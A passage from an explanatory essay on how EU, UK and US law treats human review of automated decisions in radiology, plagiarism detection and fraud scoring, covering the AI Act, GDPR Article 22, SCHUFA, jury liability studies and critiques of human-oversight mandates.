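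Article 14 does not mention automation neglect, which means giving the software's output too little weight. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did this, and a warning against over-reliance could make such readers perform worse. The duty to enable correct interpretation might cover this problem, but only if suppliers explain when to trust the output as well as when to doubt it.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

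Under the amended Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under listed European safety laws. The list includes medical device law, which requires an outside assessment for most software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, so cancer-detection software is generally high-risk.

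The other reason is that the system's intended use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including education and access to essential services.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

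| Use | Class under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer on mammograms or MRI scans | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring students for cheating during exams | High-risk, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Checking submitted essays for plagiarism | Not high-risk, according to draft guidelines | – |
| Detecting payment fraud | Not high-risk | – |
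| Scoring benefit claimants for likely fraud | High-risk, according to draft guidelines | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects the final version by the end of 2026.

Even in 2028, the duties may not reach all radiology software. The amended Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vara replaced its underlying models three times during the German screening study, so whether software like this stays exempt could depend on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws give equivalent or better protection. It may then limit the corresponding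 AI Act duties, including those in Article 14, as long as overall protection does not fall.

In education, Annex III covers systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour "during tests". The European Commission counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour, but only in a supervised test. Its page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, excludes software that compares homework with a database of existing content, because students wrote the work unsupervised and the check comes afterwards. The examples do not mention AI-writing detectors, but the same reasoning would exclude them.

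That reasoning concerns the intrusiveness of live monitoring and does little to protect a student accused over an essay, though the accusation can damage her education as much as one from an exam hall. A detector intended for admissions might still be high-risk, because another entry covers systems that determine access to a university. A detector intended to help set final grades might also be high-risk, although it estimates who wrote a text and does not measure what the student knows.

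Payment-fraud detection is outside the list for a simpler reason. Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, and a model that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent does not do this. The credit entry also explicitly exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission, this exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but it then holds even if a lender later uses the output in a credit assessment. A bank could therefore refuse a loan partly because of a fraud score from a system that never had to meet the high-risk requirements.

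The exception does not cover checks for money laundering, but the entry includes these only if the system also assesses creditworthiness. For public benefits, however, the European Commission gives the example of a high-risk system that predicts fraud when assessing unemployment claims. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS would probably be high-risk too, while a bank's payment model would not.

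A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, since the system's purpose stays the same. Human involvement can matter indirectly, because the Act exempts some Annex III systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, or improve work a person has already finished, provided they do not profile people. The European Commission lists software that confirms or dismisses an exam supervisor's suspicion of cheating as one example of an exempt system. This seems too generous, because if the software responds to the same nervous glances that made the supervisor suspicious, its agreement adds little evidence but may make an accusation more likely.

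### When does a decision count as automated?

Systems outside the high-risk class still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, it normally needs the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

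A bank that declines a card payment in a fraction of a second cannot have a person approve the decision first. One refused purchase may not be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a frozen account probably is. The GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The customer's protection then comes mostly after the decision and depends on how quickly she can reach someone able to reverse it.

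A screening programme that let software clear mammograms without a human reader would be subject to the stricter rule for health data, if a decision not to recall a woman counts as significant. In plagiarism screening, a teacher usually makes the final decision, so the question is whether the teacher's involvement is meaningful.

The 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, issued by European data-protection regulators, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. A teacher who sees only a detector's percentage would fail this test even if university rules let her dismiss the case. She would come closer to passing if she also considered the student's explanation, references and earlier drafts.

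The EU Court of Justice considered a related question in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and the bank refused her the loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose how it weighted different information. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

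The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Article 22 would then not apply to the agency, and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated because it did not have the formula.

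The ruling concerned credit, but it could also matter for fraud scores and AI-writing detectors. A university that upheld nearly every accusation based on a high detector score could not rely on its written rule that staff make the decision. The German radiologists in PRAIM, by contrast, rejected more than half of the software's alerts, so it would be hard to argue that the alerts determined their decisions.

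The Court gave no percentage at which a recipient starts to draw strongly on a score. The rate of agreement would be a poor test by itself, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an excellent system nearly all the time. Planted cases would give better evidence of whether a reviewer still makes her own judgement.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill to reword Article 22. The bill was still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

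The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, without needing one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for health data and other sensitive information, so British banks have gained more freedom than British medical screening programmes.

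The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so whether these safeguards apply still depends on the reviewer's role. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out what it expects of reviewers in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, updated in 2023. They should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have real influence over the outcome. The guidance predates the Act, but its account of a real review fits the new definition.

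### American rules for radiology software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates radiology software according to what it does for the reader. Its classifications distinguish several kinds:

- Triage software notifies clinicians that an urgent scan may need attention. It may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue.
- Detection software marks places that may be abnormal, but it is not meant to replace a radiologist's review.
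- Diagnostic software for suspected cancer describes how suspicious a lesion looks, and the clinician makes the diagnosis.

Some products combine detection and diagnosis. A product's classification affects which errors a human check can correct. If triage software misses a brain bleed, the scan stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, though perhaps later because flagged scans move ahead of it. The Norwegian proposal to pass only high-scoring mammograms to radiologists would not fit the triage class, because low-scoring exams would leave the queue. Federal quality rules for mammography also require a qualified physician to interpret each exam.

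By July 2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 authorised AI devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. None of the three classes above lets software issue a final reading without a clinician, but the FDA does not require a human reader for every use of medical AI. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image.

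Europe has gone further in radiology. In 2022 a program called ChestLink received the European safety mark for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormalities. It leaves the rest to radiologists, a form of deferral.

### Who is blamed when the reader and the software disagree?

If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may sue her for negligence. An American jury then decides whether she took the care a competent radiologist would have taken. Either side can use the software's output as evidence.

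Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how this might affect jurors in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 adults a short description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that AI had also missed it, while others read that AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. A control group read about a radiologist who did not use AI.

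For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI flag, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 56% when no AI was used. For the cancer, the figures were about 79%, 64% and 65%. Overruling a correct flag therefore made the radiologist look more negligent, while an AI that missed the same finding gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no AI.

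The researchers also told some participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced the share siding with the patient from 73% to about 49%. The effect was smaller for the missed cancer. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to explain what share of alerts are false, which in ordinary screening is often well above half.

These participants read a summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The experiment also covered only missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and ordered a needless biopsy.

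Still, the results suggest an incentive to accept flags. If a radiologist wrongly rejects one, the record contains a warning she ignored, whereas wrongly accepting one leads to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to result in a large claim. If PRAIM's radiologists had accepted more alerts for fear of a lawsuit, they might have found a few more cancers, but they would also have recalled more healthy women. Legal pressure could make reviewers worse at removing false alarms without making them better at finding cancers that the software doesn't flag.

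In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who chose a drug dose with help from AI. In some versions the doctor followed bad advice, and in every version the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve judgements in the same way. Jurors may therefore care about ordinary medical practice as well as agreement with the machine. As AI becomes part of ordinary practice, ignoring it may become harder to defend.

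The software's maker may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Proving defect and causation may still be difficult if the radiologist could have caught the error, because the maker can argue that its product was only meant to assist her.

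The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it offers little to a customer whose payment a bank wrongly blocked or a student with an unfair mark. They would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation from an organisation whose unlawful use of their data harmed them. The claim is normally against the bank or university, not the analyst or teacher who approved the flag.

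### Does requiring a human reviewer make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. His first objection is that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. They often fail to spot the software's errors, and they may override it when it is right.

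He therefore argues that a human-oversight rule can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although the agency chose the software and a vendor built it. The rule would then leave people worse off than an admission that nobody can correct the system's errors, because that admission might have stopped the agency from using the system.

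Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

His first objection is too broad for the fields described here, because people can correct some kinds of error when they have the evidence and the time, as Higgins did with the journal manuscripts. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even though oversight sometimes works, because its success varies so much between tasks that an agency cannot know in advance whether it will work for its own.

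The AI Act partly addresses his concern about legitimacy. A supplier of a listed high-risk system must meet requirements for accuracy, data and risk management even if it adds a human reviewer. Those requirements do not apply to systems that screen payments for fraud or essays for plagiarism, which are outside the high-risk class, so the argument for using them can depend much more on the promise of a human check.

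Supporters of human oversight reply that someone must answer for each decision. A student accused of cheating needs a person who can hear her explanation, give reasons and withdraw the charge. A committee that approved the detector two years earlier cannot do this. Even a very accurate system will wrongly flag some people, and public approval of the system does not help them.

This is a good reason to have a named decision-maker, but not to assume that she prevents errors. An appeal can correct a mistake that the first reviewer missed if the person hearing it is independent, sees the evidence and can reverse the decision. The New York court criticised Adelphi University partly because the same officer had decided both the case and the appeal. Appeals help only people who know that a decision went against them. A customer sees that her payment failed, but a woman whose cancer was missed by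 both the software and the radiologist doesn't know there is a decision to appeal until she falls ill.

A named decision-maker need not take all the blame for an error. An organisation can give one person the duty to explain and correct a decision while remaining responsible for the threshold, the workload and the choice of software. A radiologist should answer for ignoring a clear tumour, but if the hospital gave her too little time to examine the scan, it should answer for that.
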